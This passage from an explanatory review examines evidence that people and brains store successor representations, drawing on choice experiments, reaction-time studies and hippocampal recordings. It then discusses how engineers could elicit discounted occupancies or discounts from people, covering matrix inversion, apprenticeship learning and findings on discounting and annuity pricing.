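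Suppose a boat from the left island visits and has treasure. A planner values an island by its better boat, so this news matters most if the other boat there has been doing badly. Someone with a successor representation values the island by the boats they expect to choose, based on past trips, so the news matters only if they have been choosing that boat. Participants showed both patterns.

Participants also adjusted how much they relied on each strategy. After changes in the probabilities that left the better boat at each island the same, the successor representation received about 60% of the combined weight of the two strategies. After changes that reversed which boat was better, its share fell to 34%. This makes sense if people rely less on old choices when those choices have become a poor guide.

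A random-policy representation wouldn't produce the effect of past choices, because it treats both boats at an island as equally likely. The island experiment therefore supports the policy dependence that was missing in the apartment experiment. However, the boats were only one step from the islands. A planner who assumes they will repeat their usual choice could produce the same pattern, so the experiment is better evidence of how people predict their own behaviour than of how far ahead their stored predictions reach. It was also not preregistered.

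The difference between the two studies may come from the training. In the apartment study, participants had to take each route once before making any choices, which could lead them to learn a map that treats all routes equally. Kahn and Daw's participants chose freely on 200 trips. Neither study varied the forced trips to test this explanation.

### Reusing old solutions

People may also store several policies and choose among them when the rewards change, as the household agent did with its drawer and fridge. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* that people in earlier behavioural experiments by Tomov and colleagues tended to solve new tasks by reusing solutions from earlier ones. An algorithm that combines successor features with a choice among stored policies predicts this behaviour. A minority of people seemed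 to use a different method, which generalises from the similarity between tasks.

Hall-McMaster and colleagues tested the idea with 38 people. On each trial, participants saw the prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities, each with a different collection of gems. During training, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. The researchers then introduced new prices that made one of the other two cities the best choice, and gave no feedback on those trials.

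A planner who knew all four collections would have switched, but participants chose one of the two old favourites 69% of the time. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two in 93% of cases, so they were taking the new prices into account and not just repeating a habit.

But switching would have gained them little, because with the experiment's gem numbers and prices, the better old favourite earned an average of 165 per trial and the best city earned 180. Participants had also chosen each of the other two cities on only about 6% of training trials. Those who remembered these cities less accurately reused their old favourites more, so part of the effect may reflect sensible caution about options they barely knew. Each "policy" was also a single choice, so the experiment doesn't show that people store occupancies over long sequences.

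### Mazes without food

The dependence on past behaviour might explain an old puzzle about latent learning, in which animals explore a maze without reward and later learn faster when food appears. In experiments by Karn and Munn, exploration helped rats more if each trial ended where food would later be than if they explored for the same length of time but were taken out from anywhere in the maze.

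In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) reproduced this in simulations. Their agent used neural networks to learn occupancies during 50 trials without reward, followed by 50 with reward. When the unrewarded trials ended at the future goal, the agent's predictions already favoured movement towards it, and the agent learned fastest once the reward appeared. Longer undirected exploration helped less, as did trials that ended at the wrong place. A model-based agent used for comparison didn't show these differences.

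The fit with the rats is suggestive, but it may partly come from how the researchers built the agent. Except in the undirected condition, they had it replay extra transitions from the end point to itself, to represent the time rats spend confined in the goal box. These transitions also increase the predicted occupancy of the end point, and the agent couldn't master the task without them. All the behavioural comparisons were with rats, so the simulations don't show whether people learn in the same way.

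The model makes a testable prediction. In simulations, one-way doors during exploration helped the successor-representation agent solve the maze later without doors, but didn't help the comparison agent. An earlier rat study by Daub didn't include the combination of one-way doors during exploration and no doors afterward.

### Learning from one response to the next

Most of these experiments involve short sequences. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) instead analyses long runs of responses from an earlier experiment. Participants saw 1,500 cues in a row and pressed the right keys for each as quickly as they could. Unknown to them, the cues followed a random walk through a network of 15 states. In one version, the network consisted of three tightly connected clusters.

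People respond faster to cues they expect, so their reaction times are evidence of what they predict. In the clustered network, participants were slower when the walk crossed into another cluster, even though that move was just as likely as any other single step. A successor representation explains the delay because someone inside a cluster can expect to spend most of the next several steps there.

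Kahn and colleagues compared several learning rules, with between 173 and 185 participants for each kind of network:

- a recency rule, which expects whatever has appeared often of late, regardless of the current cue
- a one-step rule, which learns which cue follows which
- a fixed successor representation, calculated from the whole sequence
- a successor representation that people update after every cue

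On its own, the recency rule predicted reaction times better than any of the others, but the best model combined it with the updated successor representation. Replacing the successor representation with one-step predictions in this model worsened the fit in all three networks. The difference was small for each person, between about 0.3 and 1.0 units of log-likelihood over 1,000 responses, but consistent enough across people to be statistically clear.

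The researchers also estimated how much people relied on each of two ways of learning these predictions. With Dayan's one-step rule, someone who sees A, B and C in turn needs to see another move from A to B before A predicts C, whereas an eligibility trace connects A with C immediately. On a scale from 0 (one-step learning only) to 1 (learning almost entirely through traces), the average estimates were between 0.64 and 0.79.

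A more direct comparison gave a similar result. People responded to a cue about 30 milliseconds faster when it had recently appeared two steps after the cue they had just seen than in similar sequences where it hadn't. A matching test for one-step learning found no significant effect, but it had only about a sixth as many sequences and could have missed an effect of the same size.

Traces would help people form a map of the apartments from a single trip along each route, as Musial and colleagues suggest. But traces wouldn't help with transition revaluation, because the shorter trips never included the starting room.

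This study comes closest to measuring discounted occupancy in people. The estimated discount factors averaged between 0.72 and 0.89 per cue, depending on the network, or effective horizons of 3.5 to 9.4 cues. But participants made no choices between rewards, so these estimates reflect how far ahead they prepared their responses and may be unrelated to how much they value later rewards. Kahn and colleagues leave open whether the same discount factor would apply to people's choices.

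Evidence from response times may not apply to choices. In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, participants learned the layout of a museum whose rooms formed several wings. In preregistered analyses, a successor representation best accounted for their response times, but a model that explicitly represented the wings best accounted for their choices.

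### Separate memories instead of a table

People might also produce the 2017 results without storing a table of occupancies. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) simulated the picture experiment with a model of episodic memory, the memory for individual events. The model stores each picture with its reward and a context, which is a fading record of the pictures that came before. To value a starting picture, it retrieves a memory that matches the picture and the current context, uses that memory to retrieve another, and adds up the rewards stored in the memories it retrieves.

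Old memories remain after the links swap. When the model starts at A1 and reaches A2, it has an old memory of A3, whose context includes both A2 and A1, and a newer memory of B3, whose context includes A2 but not A1. The traces of A1 make the old memory a slightly better match, so the model sometimes retrieves A3, the wrong ending. When the payments swap instead, A3 still belongs to the same sequence, so this source of confusion doesn't arise.

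The model's average revaluation scores were 0.52 after the payments swapped and 0.34 after the links swapped. This gap is in the same direction as in people but more than twice as large. Like a successor representation, the model stores information that spans several steps, since its context records more than the previous picture. But this information describes where the person has been, and the model works out the future only when it needs a value.

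Giallanza and colleagues didn't simulate policy revaluation, so we don't know whether their model would reproduce people's difficulty with it in the castle or their ease in the apartments.

### What could settle the question

The reaction-time study is the clearest evidence that people learn predictions spanning several steps, because one-step predictions fitted the data worse even after allowing for recency. The revaluation results are less direct evidence, because a planner that learns transitions slowly can explain the apartment results with only one-step links, and episodic memories can explain at least the first 2017 experiment.

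It is less clear whether stored predictions depend on a person's policy. The castle and island experiments suggest that they do, while the apartment results suggest that some don't. An ordinary successor matrix would describe where a person expects to go given how they usually act, while a random-policy one would describe where they would end up if they chose at random. Pitis's proposal needs occupancies for a particular plan, and neither matrix would automatically supply them for a plan the person has never followed.

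Musial and colleagues suggest giving people more of the shorter trips after a transition change. A planner who learns transitions slowly should improve with each trip, while someone relying on stored occupancies should keep choosing the old route until they travel from the starting room again. They also suggest making transitions and rewards uncertain, which would help distinguish the models. An experiment could also vary whether participants must take every route at first. If forced trips create the random-policy map, people who choose freely from the start should again struggle with policy revaluation.

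## Do brain recordings show predictions of future occupancy?

Choices and response times give only indirect evidence of stored occupancies. If the brain keeps something like a successor representation, some neurons should encode its entries, and their activity should change with an animal's habits. Researchers have mostly looked for these neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation.

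### A place cell as a column of M

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. On the traditional view, a place cell signals where the animal is now. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposed that each cell represents a possible future location and fires in proportion to the animal's expected occupancy of it. The population's activity at any moment then represents one row of M, while a single cell's activity across the animal's successive locations represents one column.

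If the workshop robot had a place cell for the workbench, it would fire most at the workbench, 88% as strongly in the corridor and 72% as strongly at the charger. These percentages are first-visit factors, so we can't tell from the shape of a place field whether the brain counts occupancy in steps or in seconds.

In an open room, this theory and the traditional one both predict a roughly round field that fades with distance. Stachenfeld and colleagues looked for situations where the predictions from M would differ from those of two simpler rules, one based on straight-line distance and the other on the length of the path around obstacles.

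| Rule | Does the field stop at a wall? | Does it stretch backwards along a habitual route? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | No | No |
| Path length | Yes | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | Yes |

The backward stretch arises because an animal that always runs the same way can predict a location before reaching it, but won't return after passing it. With γ = 0.8 per step, the cell for a location on a one-way track would fire at 80% of its peak one step before that location, 64% two steps before it and not at all just after it.

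Stachenfeld and colleagues compared their simulations with published recordings from rodents. Place fields did shift backwards on tracks where the animals repeatedly ran in one direction. When experimenters put a barrier in a maze, nearby fields changed more than distant ones. In a ring-shaped water maze with a hidden platform, the section with the platform had the most place fields and the section just before it the second most. M can explain this clustering too, as a backward shift. But it also predicts larger fields near the platform, where the animals lingered, whereas the recorded fields were about the same size everywhere.

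The theory also covers grid cells, which lie in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and fire at regularly spaced locations. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that these cells represent the eigenvectors of M, patterns that M rescales without changing their shape. These patterns are the same for every γ, since an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ is also an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue 1/(1−γλ). One set of grid cells could therefore support predictions at several horizons. In rectangular rooms, however, the simulated patterns can have different spacing along the two walls, while real grid cells usually have about the same spacing in all directions.

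### The hippocampus's output

*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that M may describe a later stage of processing, the subiculum, better than it describes place cells. The subiculum is the main output region of the hippocampus, and some of its cells fire along walls and others in corners. Rats and mice spend much of their time running along walls and pausing in corners, so a map of expected occupancy should contain similar patterns.

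The researchers used simulated place cells as inputs to a model that learned their expected future activity along the paths of real animals. In a one-metre square box, 5% of the resulting units counted as corner cells, compared with 7% of recorded cells and none of the inputs. They then compared the spatial structure of the model's activity with recordings from the subiculum in 14 animals and from CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells, in eight rats.

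| Model | Correlation with subiculum | Correlation with CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions learned from real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Predictions learned from random paths | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Place cells without prediction | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Predictions based on real paths fitted activity in the subiculum significantly better than either alternative, which is evidence that this activity depends on behaviour, as M requires. In CA1, the differences weren't significant, so ordinary place-cell activity is weak evidence for M. The 2017 theory could still be right, because animals in an open box have weaker habits than animals on a track, and M could have other inputs.

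The best-fitting discount factors were about 0.995 for the subiculum and 0.9 for CA1. Bennett and colleagues sampled the animals' positions 10 to 12 times per second, so these factors correspond to horizons of roughly 20 seconds and 1 second.

### Prediction or association?

Early human evidence came mostly from similarities between patterns of brain activity. In an experiment by Schapiro and colleagues that the 2017 paper reanalysed, people watched abstract pictures whose order followed a network with several clusters. Pictures from the same cluster produced similar activity in the hippocampus. M predicts this, but so does any process that links pictures seen close together in time. Similarity between two patterns is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the brain represents the past or the future.

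A one-way sequence provides a better test. Suppose someone has learned the sequence A–B–C–D and then sees only B. The main accounts predict different activity for the missing items:

| Account | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor representation with γ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Planning with a one-step model | None | Strong | Weaker |
| One-way link to the next item | None | Strong | None |
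| Association by co-occurrence | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Memory of the surrounding context | Strong | Strong | Weaker |

Ekman, Kusch and colleagues ran this test with 35 people in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex* (2023). They measured brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Participants saw four dots flash in a fixed order about 500 times, with a new dot every 117 milliseconds. On some later trials, only one dot appeared. Each part of the primary visual cortex responds to a particular part of the visual field, so the researchers could look for activity in the parts that respond to the missing dots' locations.

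Activity was higher at the locations of later dots than at those of earlier dots. M fitted the data slightly better than co-occurrence did (p = 0.028). The average fitted γ was only 0.14, which gives the next dot a weight of 0.14 and the one after it a weight of 0.02. The result is therefore strong evidence of a forward direction but weak evidence of prediction several steps ahead. The researchers didn't include a model with only one-way links to the next dot.

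Hippocampal activity also favoured later dots. But when participants later saw single dots in a separate task, the activity reflected how close other dots were in time, whether earlier or later, and this pattern fitted better than M did. Ekman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a stored M from planning. Planning seems less likely because participants had nothing to decide when a single dot appeared. Earlier reports of similar activity came from tasks in which people were planning or evaluating choices.

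In *Sleep strengthens successor representations of learned sequences in humans* (He, Büchel and colleagues, 2026), 26 people learned a sequence of 50 pictures, took a nap, and then saw the pictures in an unrelated order while watching for repeats. The researchers could use electrical activity at the scalp to decode the category of the picture that had come next in the learned sequence, but not that of the previous picture or the one two steps ahead. A one-way link from each picture to the next is enough to explain this result. The training may also have favoured the forward direction, because participants practised recalling the sequence in that order.

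The signal tended to be stronger in participants who spent a larger share of the nap in deep sleep (Spearman's rho = 0.45). But He and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed awake, so the correlation doesn't show that sleep strengthened the predictions.

Recordings from individual neurons show more clearly that people store relationships between events, but not that these relationships point forwards. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024) recorded from 17 patients who had electrodes in their brains as part of their epilepsy treatment. The patients saw six pictures in an order that followed the links of a pyramid-shaped network. Neurons that initially responded most to one picture came to respond more to its neighbours in the network, and kept doing so after the order stopped following the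 network.

The patients were doing unrelated tasks, and none reported noticing a network, so deliberate planning probably doesn't explain the activity. The activity also closely resembled a template based on expected future visits, which places pictures that tend to recur close together in time nearer to each other than the number of links between them suggests. But the sequence could cross each link in either direction, so any picture that could follow another could also precede it. An association between pictures that often appeared close together could therefore produce much the same pattern.

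### When the brain also represents the past

*The brain hierarchically represents the past and future during multistep anticipation* (Tarder-Stoll, Baldassano and Aly, 2024) conflicts most clearly with a purely forward-looking map. In the study, 32 people learned circular sequences of eight virtual-reality environments. Each set of environments appeared in two different orders, called the green path and the blue path. In the scanner, participants saw one environment and a path colour, then judged which of two other environments would come sooner.

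The hippocampus represented nearby environments on the chosen path, and this representation weakened gradually with distance in both directions. The width of the pattern was 1.8 steps into the future and 2.3 steps into the past, but the difference wasn't significant. On a circular path, M gives the environment just visited less weight than any other, but still some, because the participant will reach it again in seven steps. With γ = 0.9, its weight would be about half that of the next environment.

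Memory for the surrounding context explains this result more naturally, because someone who remembers an event may also recall what happened just before and after it. Context could also help people work out which path they are on. The hippocampus might still hold forward predictions alongside these memories, but this experiment doesn't isolate them. The effect was also small. Once the researchers excluded the current environment, the fitted curve explained about 3% of the variation in hippocampal activity.

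A forward bias wouldn't rule out context memory either. As He and colleagues point out, one standard model of context memory also favours later events during recall, and recent work has combined this model with the successor representation. The two accounts are therefore closer than the table above suggests.

### Different horizons in different regions

Place fields get larger from one end of the hippocampus to the other. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that the larger fields correspond to higher values of the discount factor γ, so the hippocampus might keep several successor matrices, each with a different γ.

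*Predictive Representations in Hippocampal and Prefrontal Hierarchies* proposes a similar back-to-front arrangement in the human hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning. In the virtual-reality study, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues found wider representations towards the front of two regions that process scenes. In the retrosplenial cortex, only the forward width increased, as M would predict. In the parahippocampal place area, both the forward and backward widths increased, but the gradient in their average disappeared once the researchers controlled for how strongly each part represented the current scene.

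These exploratory analyses support the idea that brain regions cover different spans of time, but a span that includes the past isn't a discount factor for the future. A region's horizon also doesn't measure how much a person values later rewards.

### Learning M without a fixed time step

The learning rule for M updates a prediction after every step, but neurons have no obvious equivalent of a step. In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a simulated network learns M in continuous time. It has one layer of cells for the animal's current state and a second for predicted states. The strength of the connection from cell i in the first layer to cell j in the second comes to represent M(i,j).

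A connection gets stronger when the first cell fires a few milliseconds before the second. It also gets weaker whenever the first cell fires, by an amount that depends on the connection's current strength. Suppose the animal moves from A to B, and the network has already learned that B leads to C. As the animal enters B, the cell for A has just stopped firing and the cell for B starts to activate the predictive cell for C. The connection from A to C therefore gets stronger, even though C may be several seconds away. Over repeated trips, predictions spread backwards one state at a time, as in temporal-difference learning.

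Bono and colleagues prove that their network follows a standard form of temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces. When the animal spends a long time in each state, the network learns almost entirely from individual steps between one state and the next. When the same cells fire in rapid succession, as they do when the brain replays a past journey, the network learns from the whole journey at once. In simulations, frequent replay at first and less later led to fast early learning and a low final error.

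The network needs no fixed time step, but it discounts in an unusual way. The discount for each state falls hyperbolically with the time spent there, and the discounts for successive states multiply. To see what this implies, suppose that spending t seconds in a state gives a discount of 1/(1 + 0.25t), and compare this with an exponential discount, exp(−0.25t), for a journey of four seconds:

| How the brain divides the journey | Hyperbolic within each state | Exponential |
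|---|---|---|
| One state of 4 s | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Two states of 2 s | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Four states of 1 s | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Forty states of 0.1 s | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Under the hyperbolic rule, the discount depends on how the brain divides the world into states. If an animal learns to distinguish the two halves of a corridor, it will discount anything beyond the corridor more heavily, even though the journey takes just as long. So a brain can work without equal time steps and still lack the invariance that Pitis wanted. In the network, the discount also depends on how fast cells fire, so it can differ between states, as Γ can.

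This shows that neurons could learn M but isn't evidence that they do. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* describes another possible mechanism, which relies on rapid sequences of place-cell activity while an animal moves. In this account, cells with larger place fields make predictions over longer horizons.

### Replay, and what happens when the map changes

Replay makes brain images harder to interpret. If someone sees B and their brain quickly replays C and then D, fMRI may show activity for both, similar to what it would show if a stored row of M had activated them together. But the brain could also use replay to update M, as SR-Dyna does, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

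Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues (2025), in *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses*, looked for this connection in 39 people. Participants pressed a different key for each of six animal pictures, whose order usually followed a ring. In one version, the next picture in the ring followed 70% of the time, and three others followed 10% each. Participants responded faster to whichever of those three was nearest in the ring, which one-step probabilities can't explain. A combination of one-step probabilities and predictions with an average γ of 0.51 per picture best explained their response times.

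During occasional ten-second pauses, activity in the visual cortex suggested that participants were replaying the sequence backwards. Backward replay would be an efficient way to learn M, because a single pass can carry an update from the last step back to all the earlier ones. The hippocampus may also have replayed the sequence, but Wittkuhn and colleagues couldn't test this because they couldn't identify the pictures from its activity. The signal that matched M was stronger in people whose response times implied longer horizons (r = 0.56).

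Transition revaluation could help separate a stored M from planning in brain recordings too. Ekman and colleagues suggest a version in which the dot sequence changes. In *The Hippocampus Rapidly Integrates Sequence Representations During Novel Multistep Predictions* (Tarder-Stoll, Baldassano and Aly, 2025), the participants from the virtual-reality study watched videos that joined two of their circular sequences into one. Soon afterwards, hippocampal activity became more similar across the joined sequence than across sequences that had stayed separate. Participants who showed more of this increase were better at updating their predictions.

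If the hippocampus had learned M only from the videos, one step at a time, predictions from environments far from the new links should have remained outdated. The rapid change suggests that the brain can update more of its map through replay or recalculation. However, the researchers had told participants about the new links and asked them to fit the links into stories they had made up to remember the sequences. The similarity measure also shows that the sequences had become connected, but it doesn't show how much time people expected to spend in each environment.

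## Is occupancy easier to elicit from people than a discount?

An engineer who wants to follow Pitis's suggestion has to get numbers from people. Pitis doesn't say what to ask them, but the definition of M suggests asking what payment now would be exactly as good as receiving one unit at every visit to state j, starting from state i. That payment equals M(i,j), because M(i,j) is the value of starting in i when each visit to j earns one unit and visits to other states earn nothing.

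The engineer could tell the owner that the workshop robot is in the corridor and will earn them $1 for every step it spends at the workbench, then ask how much they would accept today in exchange. An owner who discounts by 0.9 per step and knows the robot's transition table should answer $7.01. If the engineer instead asks about $1 per second of work, the answer barely depends on the model's time step.

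This partly avoids a problem that Pitis acknowledges. The axioms concern preferences between prospects, and Pitis sees no obvious way for people to express these preferences in practice, since an agent only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state. In the payment question, both options begin in i. But the payments weren't part of the original preferences, so the owner's answer equals M(i,j) only if each dollar adds the same utility apart from discounting and the owner discounts dollars the same way as everything else.

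### A belief and a preference in one number

The answer depends both on what the owner expects the robot to do and on how much they care about later work. Suppose two people each own a robot that is already at its workbench, and both answer $5. One has a discount factor of 0.8 and expects the robot to work forever, which gives 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The other has a discount factor of 0.9 but thinks the robot has an 11% chance of breaking down for good after each step, which gives 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.89) ≈ 5. If the engineer makes both robots unbreakable, the workbench is still worth $5 to the impatient owner but $10 to the patient one, a difference the engineer couldn't have predicted from their answers.

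The robot's records are probably a better guide to breakdowns than the owner's impressions, but only the owner can supply the discount. The engineer could separate these judgments by telling the owner exactly when the robot will be at the workbench and asking only what that schedule is worth, though this is an ordinary question about discounting a stream of payments.

### What a 10% error does to value

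Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward stream by 11%, while overstating a state's occupancy by 10% increases that state's contribution to the value by 10%.

A half-life works as well as an occupancy here and requires only one answer. The half-life is 69.0 steps at γ = 0.990 and 76.7 steps at 0.991, so an 11% error in value corresponds to an 11% error in the answer. If the discount is constant, the engineer can calculate every occupancy from the half-life and the robot's transition table. Occupancies are therefore mainly worth asking for when the discount varies.

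Asking for many occupancies could help if the errors are independent. If ten states contribute equally to value and each answer is typically off by 10%, the total is typically off by about 3%. But if someone overstates every occupancy by 10%, the total is also 10% too high.

### Turning occupancies back into discounts

An engineer may need the discounts behind someone's answers, for instance to evaluate a policy the person never considered. Since M = (I − ΓP)⁻¹, we can recover them by rearranging:

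ΓP = I − M⁻¹

Each row of P adds up to 1, so each row of ΓP adds up to the discount for that state. Take the earlier example with states A and B, where M = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]. Its inverse is [[0.75, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.75]]. Subtracting this from I gives

ΓP = [[0.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]]

Both rows add up to 0.5, the discount factor we started with. Dividing by 0.5 gives back the equal chances of moving to A or B.

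Now suppose the person says 1.6 instead of 0.5 for the occupancy of B from A, and leaves the other three answers alone. The same calculation gives

ΓP = [[−0.03, 1.10], [0.34, −0.03]]

The negative entries would need negative probabilities or negative discounts, so no process fits these answers. The contradiction is also visible without inverting anything. The first-visit factor from A to B would be 1.6/1.5, or 1.07. After reaching B, the agent can expect 0.5 discounted visits to A, which count as 1.07 × 0.5 = 0.53 from the start. Adding the present visit gives at least 1.53 visits to A, but the person said 1.5.

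With three of the answers fixed, the remaining one can be anything from 0 to 1.5 if the discount can vary by state. It must be 0.5 if the discount is constant, because both rows then have the same total. If the engineer allows variable discounts and the person says 0.6 by mistake, the engineer will infer discounts of 0.54 in A and 0.49 in B, along with slightly wrong transition probabilities. The engineer can't tell from the answers whether the person made a mistake or really does discount the two states differently.

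The inversion is much more sensitive to errors at long horizons. At γ = 0.99, the correct matrix for the same two states is [[50.5, 49.5], [49.5, 50.5]]. If the person overstates the occupancy of B from A by more than about 2%, no process fits. If they say 45 instead of 49.5, which is 9% too low, a process fits, but its agent has an 86% chance of staying in A at each step instead of 50%. So a moderate error in M does little harm when the engineer uses M to value the policy it describes, but it can make the discounts and transitions calculated from M badly wrong.

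### How many questions?

For a problem with n states, a full matrix has n² entries and covers only one policy. In a small grid example from Carvalho and colleagues, the occupancy of one state on the way to a goal is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it follows the best policy. Anyone answering the question therefore has to know which policy the agent will follow. In the paper on source traces, Pitis acknowledges that an agent that chooses its actions may need a separate matrix for each policy, unless small changes in policy cause only small changes in the matrix.

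If the engineer already knows the transition probabilities, most of these answers are redundant, because only the discounts are missing. One total per state is enough. Let h(i) be the payment now that is as good as one unit on every step from now on, starting in i. This is the total of row i of M. The Bellman equation for M then gives

Γ(i) = (h(i) − 1) / Σ P(i,k) h(k)

In the cliff example with a risk of slipping, the totals were 17.5 for the high path and 10 for each of the others. An agent on the high path has an equal chance of staying there or slipping to the middle path, so the formula gives 16.5/(0.5 × 17.5 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.2, the correct discount. The usual horizon formula gave a meaningless −5 for that discount, but someone could state a total of 17.5. For each action, the engineer can ask what the total would be if the agent took that action once and then returned to the usual policy.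 They can then use the resulting discounts to calculate M for any other policy.

The table compares the number of answers for a problem with 10 states and 3 actions in each state.

| What the person states | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| A discount factor, half-life or horizon | 1 |
| Γ for every state and action | 30 |
| A total for every state and action, with known transitions | 30 |
| M for one policy | 100 |
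| M for every policy that picks one action per state | about 5.9 million |

Asking for totals doesn't remove the sensitivity to errors. Suppose the correct total is 100 from both A and B, but the person says 110 for A. If the agent is equally likely to move to either state, the formula gives a discount of 1.04 in A and 0.94 in B. These discounts reproduce the stated totals, so values under this policy are off by at most 10%. But under a policy that stays in A forever, a discount of 1.04 makes the total infinite.

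### Asking about a few features

The engineer can also ask about a few features of the robot's behaviour, such as time spent working, time spent charging and number of collisions, instead of asking about every state. With five features and one starting point, the engineer needs five answers per policy, however many states there are. These totals are successor features, so their weighted sum is the policy's value.

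Feature totals are harder to interpret than a table of states. Pitis points out that several features can occur in the same state, so their totals don't separate causes as the table does. If the radio is on exactly when the robot is working, the totals for radio time and work time are identical. Five feature totals also don't contain enough information to recover the discount for each state.

Designers can already specify something close to an occupancy with the working method in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), where they state how often an agent should do something. In one task, an agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Each percentage corresponds to a normalised occupancy, the discounted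 time during which the condition holds divided by all discounted time. During training, the algorithm increases the penalty for any condition the agent is violating and reduces it once the agent complies.

The usual alternative is to choose the penalties by hand. Roy and colleagues tried seven sizes for each penalty. With two conditions, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still did its main task well. With three conditions, none of the 343 combinations did. This is good evidence that penalties are hard to choose. Designers at least understand what a percentage between 0 and 100 means.

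But these percentages are targets for the agent, whereas Pitis wants to know how much discounted time a given plan will produce. Roy and colleagues also average over all steps equally in practice, so the designer's percentage contains no time preference. Their experiments test how well agents learn to meet the targets, not whether people find percentages easier to state than discounts.

### Learning totals from demonstrations

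With apprenticeship learning, people don't have to give any numbers. In Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 version, an expert demonstrates a task, and the algorithm adds up the discounted features in each demonstration and averages these sums across demonstrations. Suppose the owner steers the robot from the corridor to the workbench for three steps and then to the charger for one. At γ = 0.9, this demonstration has a working total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44 and a charging total of 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

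The algorithm then looks for a policy with similar totals. It finds the reward weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. It doesn't need to discover the expert's true weights. If the robot's totals are 2.40 and 0.70, and the owner values work at 1 and charging at −0.5, the robot's value is only 0.06 below the demonstration's. The difference would also be small with any other moderate weights.

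This shows that an engineer can obtain discounted feature totals from a person who never states one. But the engineer chose the discount factor of 0.9 used to add them up. The demonstrations show where the owner would take the robot, but not how much less the owner cares about the fifth step than the first. Pitis's result on the optimizing MDP shows that for any fixed γ below 1, some set of rewards makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, so the engineer can't identify γ from optimal behaviour without knowing something about the rewards.

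Pitis suggests inferring both the rewards and Γ from behaviour, which would need extra assumptions for the same reason. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a similar problem when people compare short pieces of behaviour and an algorithm infers the reward. The algorithm can't observe a person's discount factor. If the engineer sets a different one, the algorithm still fits rewards to the person's choices, but the resulting policy may not be one the person would think best.

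### How consistently people discount

Researchers do not appear to have asked people directly for discounted occupancies. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the separate skills needed to answer, such as discounting, pricing a stream of payments and judging how much time something takes.

Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined 927 estimates from 56 experiments. Most such experiments ask people to choose between a smaller amount soon and a larger amount later. The estimates are annual rates that work like interest rates, so a rate of 0.33 means that a reward in a year is worth 1/1.33, or about 75%, of the same reward now. The mean was 0.80 and the median 0.37, and estimates ranged from −0.4 to 13.7. After correcting for researchers' tendency to leave out implausibly low results, they put the mean at 0.33, but they note that this correction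 could be too large, since experimenters may simply measure low rates more precisely.

Annual discount rates of 0.33 and 0.80 are equivalent to daily discount factors of 0.9992 and 0.9984. Few people could say which factor describes them better, which supports Pitis's complaint about small time steps. The difference is easier to grasp in years. A payment of 1 per year forever, starting today, is worth about 4.0 at the lower rate and 2.3 at the higher one.

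Some of the spread must reflect real differences between people, but the method and setting also matter. Laboratory experiments found more impatience than field experiments, and students were less patient than broader samples. People were less patient about health than about money, and more patient about losses than about gains. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no systematic difference. Occupancies include the discount, so asking people for occupancies wouldn't avoid these influences.

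Many people also give extra weight to immediate rewards. In a common model, a person discounts at a constant rate but also multiplies all later rewards by a factor β. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. With β = 0.75, the robot's owner would accept 5.26 now instead of 7.01 for its future work. The total of each row of M would fall from 10 to 7.75, and an engineer who assumed ordinary discounting would infer a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.9. The engineer can reduce this effect by delaying both options, for example by offering the single payment next month and starting the stream then.

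### Pricing a stream of payments

A life annuity pays a fixed amount every month until the owner dies. Asking someone to price one is therefore an occupancy question with one state, being alive. If someone values $100 a month for life the same as a single payment of $10,000, their expected discounted time alive is 100 months.

Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Constraints on Valuing Annuities*, asked 2,112 American adults about such trades. One version asked how large a single payment they would need to give up $100 of their monthly Social Security pension. Another asked how much they would pay for an extra $100 a month. The choices were hypothetical, and the single payment was always in the future, to avoid the pull of immediate money. Dividing the median prices by $100 gives the corresponding occupancies:

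| | Price | Discounted months |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial value at 3% interest | $16,855 | 169 |
| Median price to sell | $13,750 | 138 |
| Median price to buy | $3,000 | 30 |

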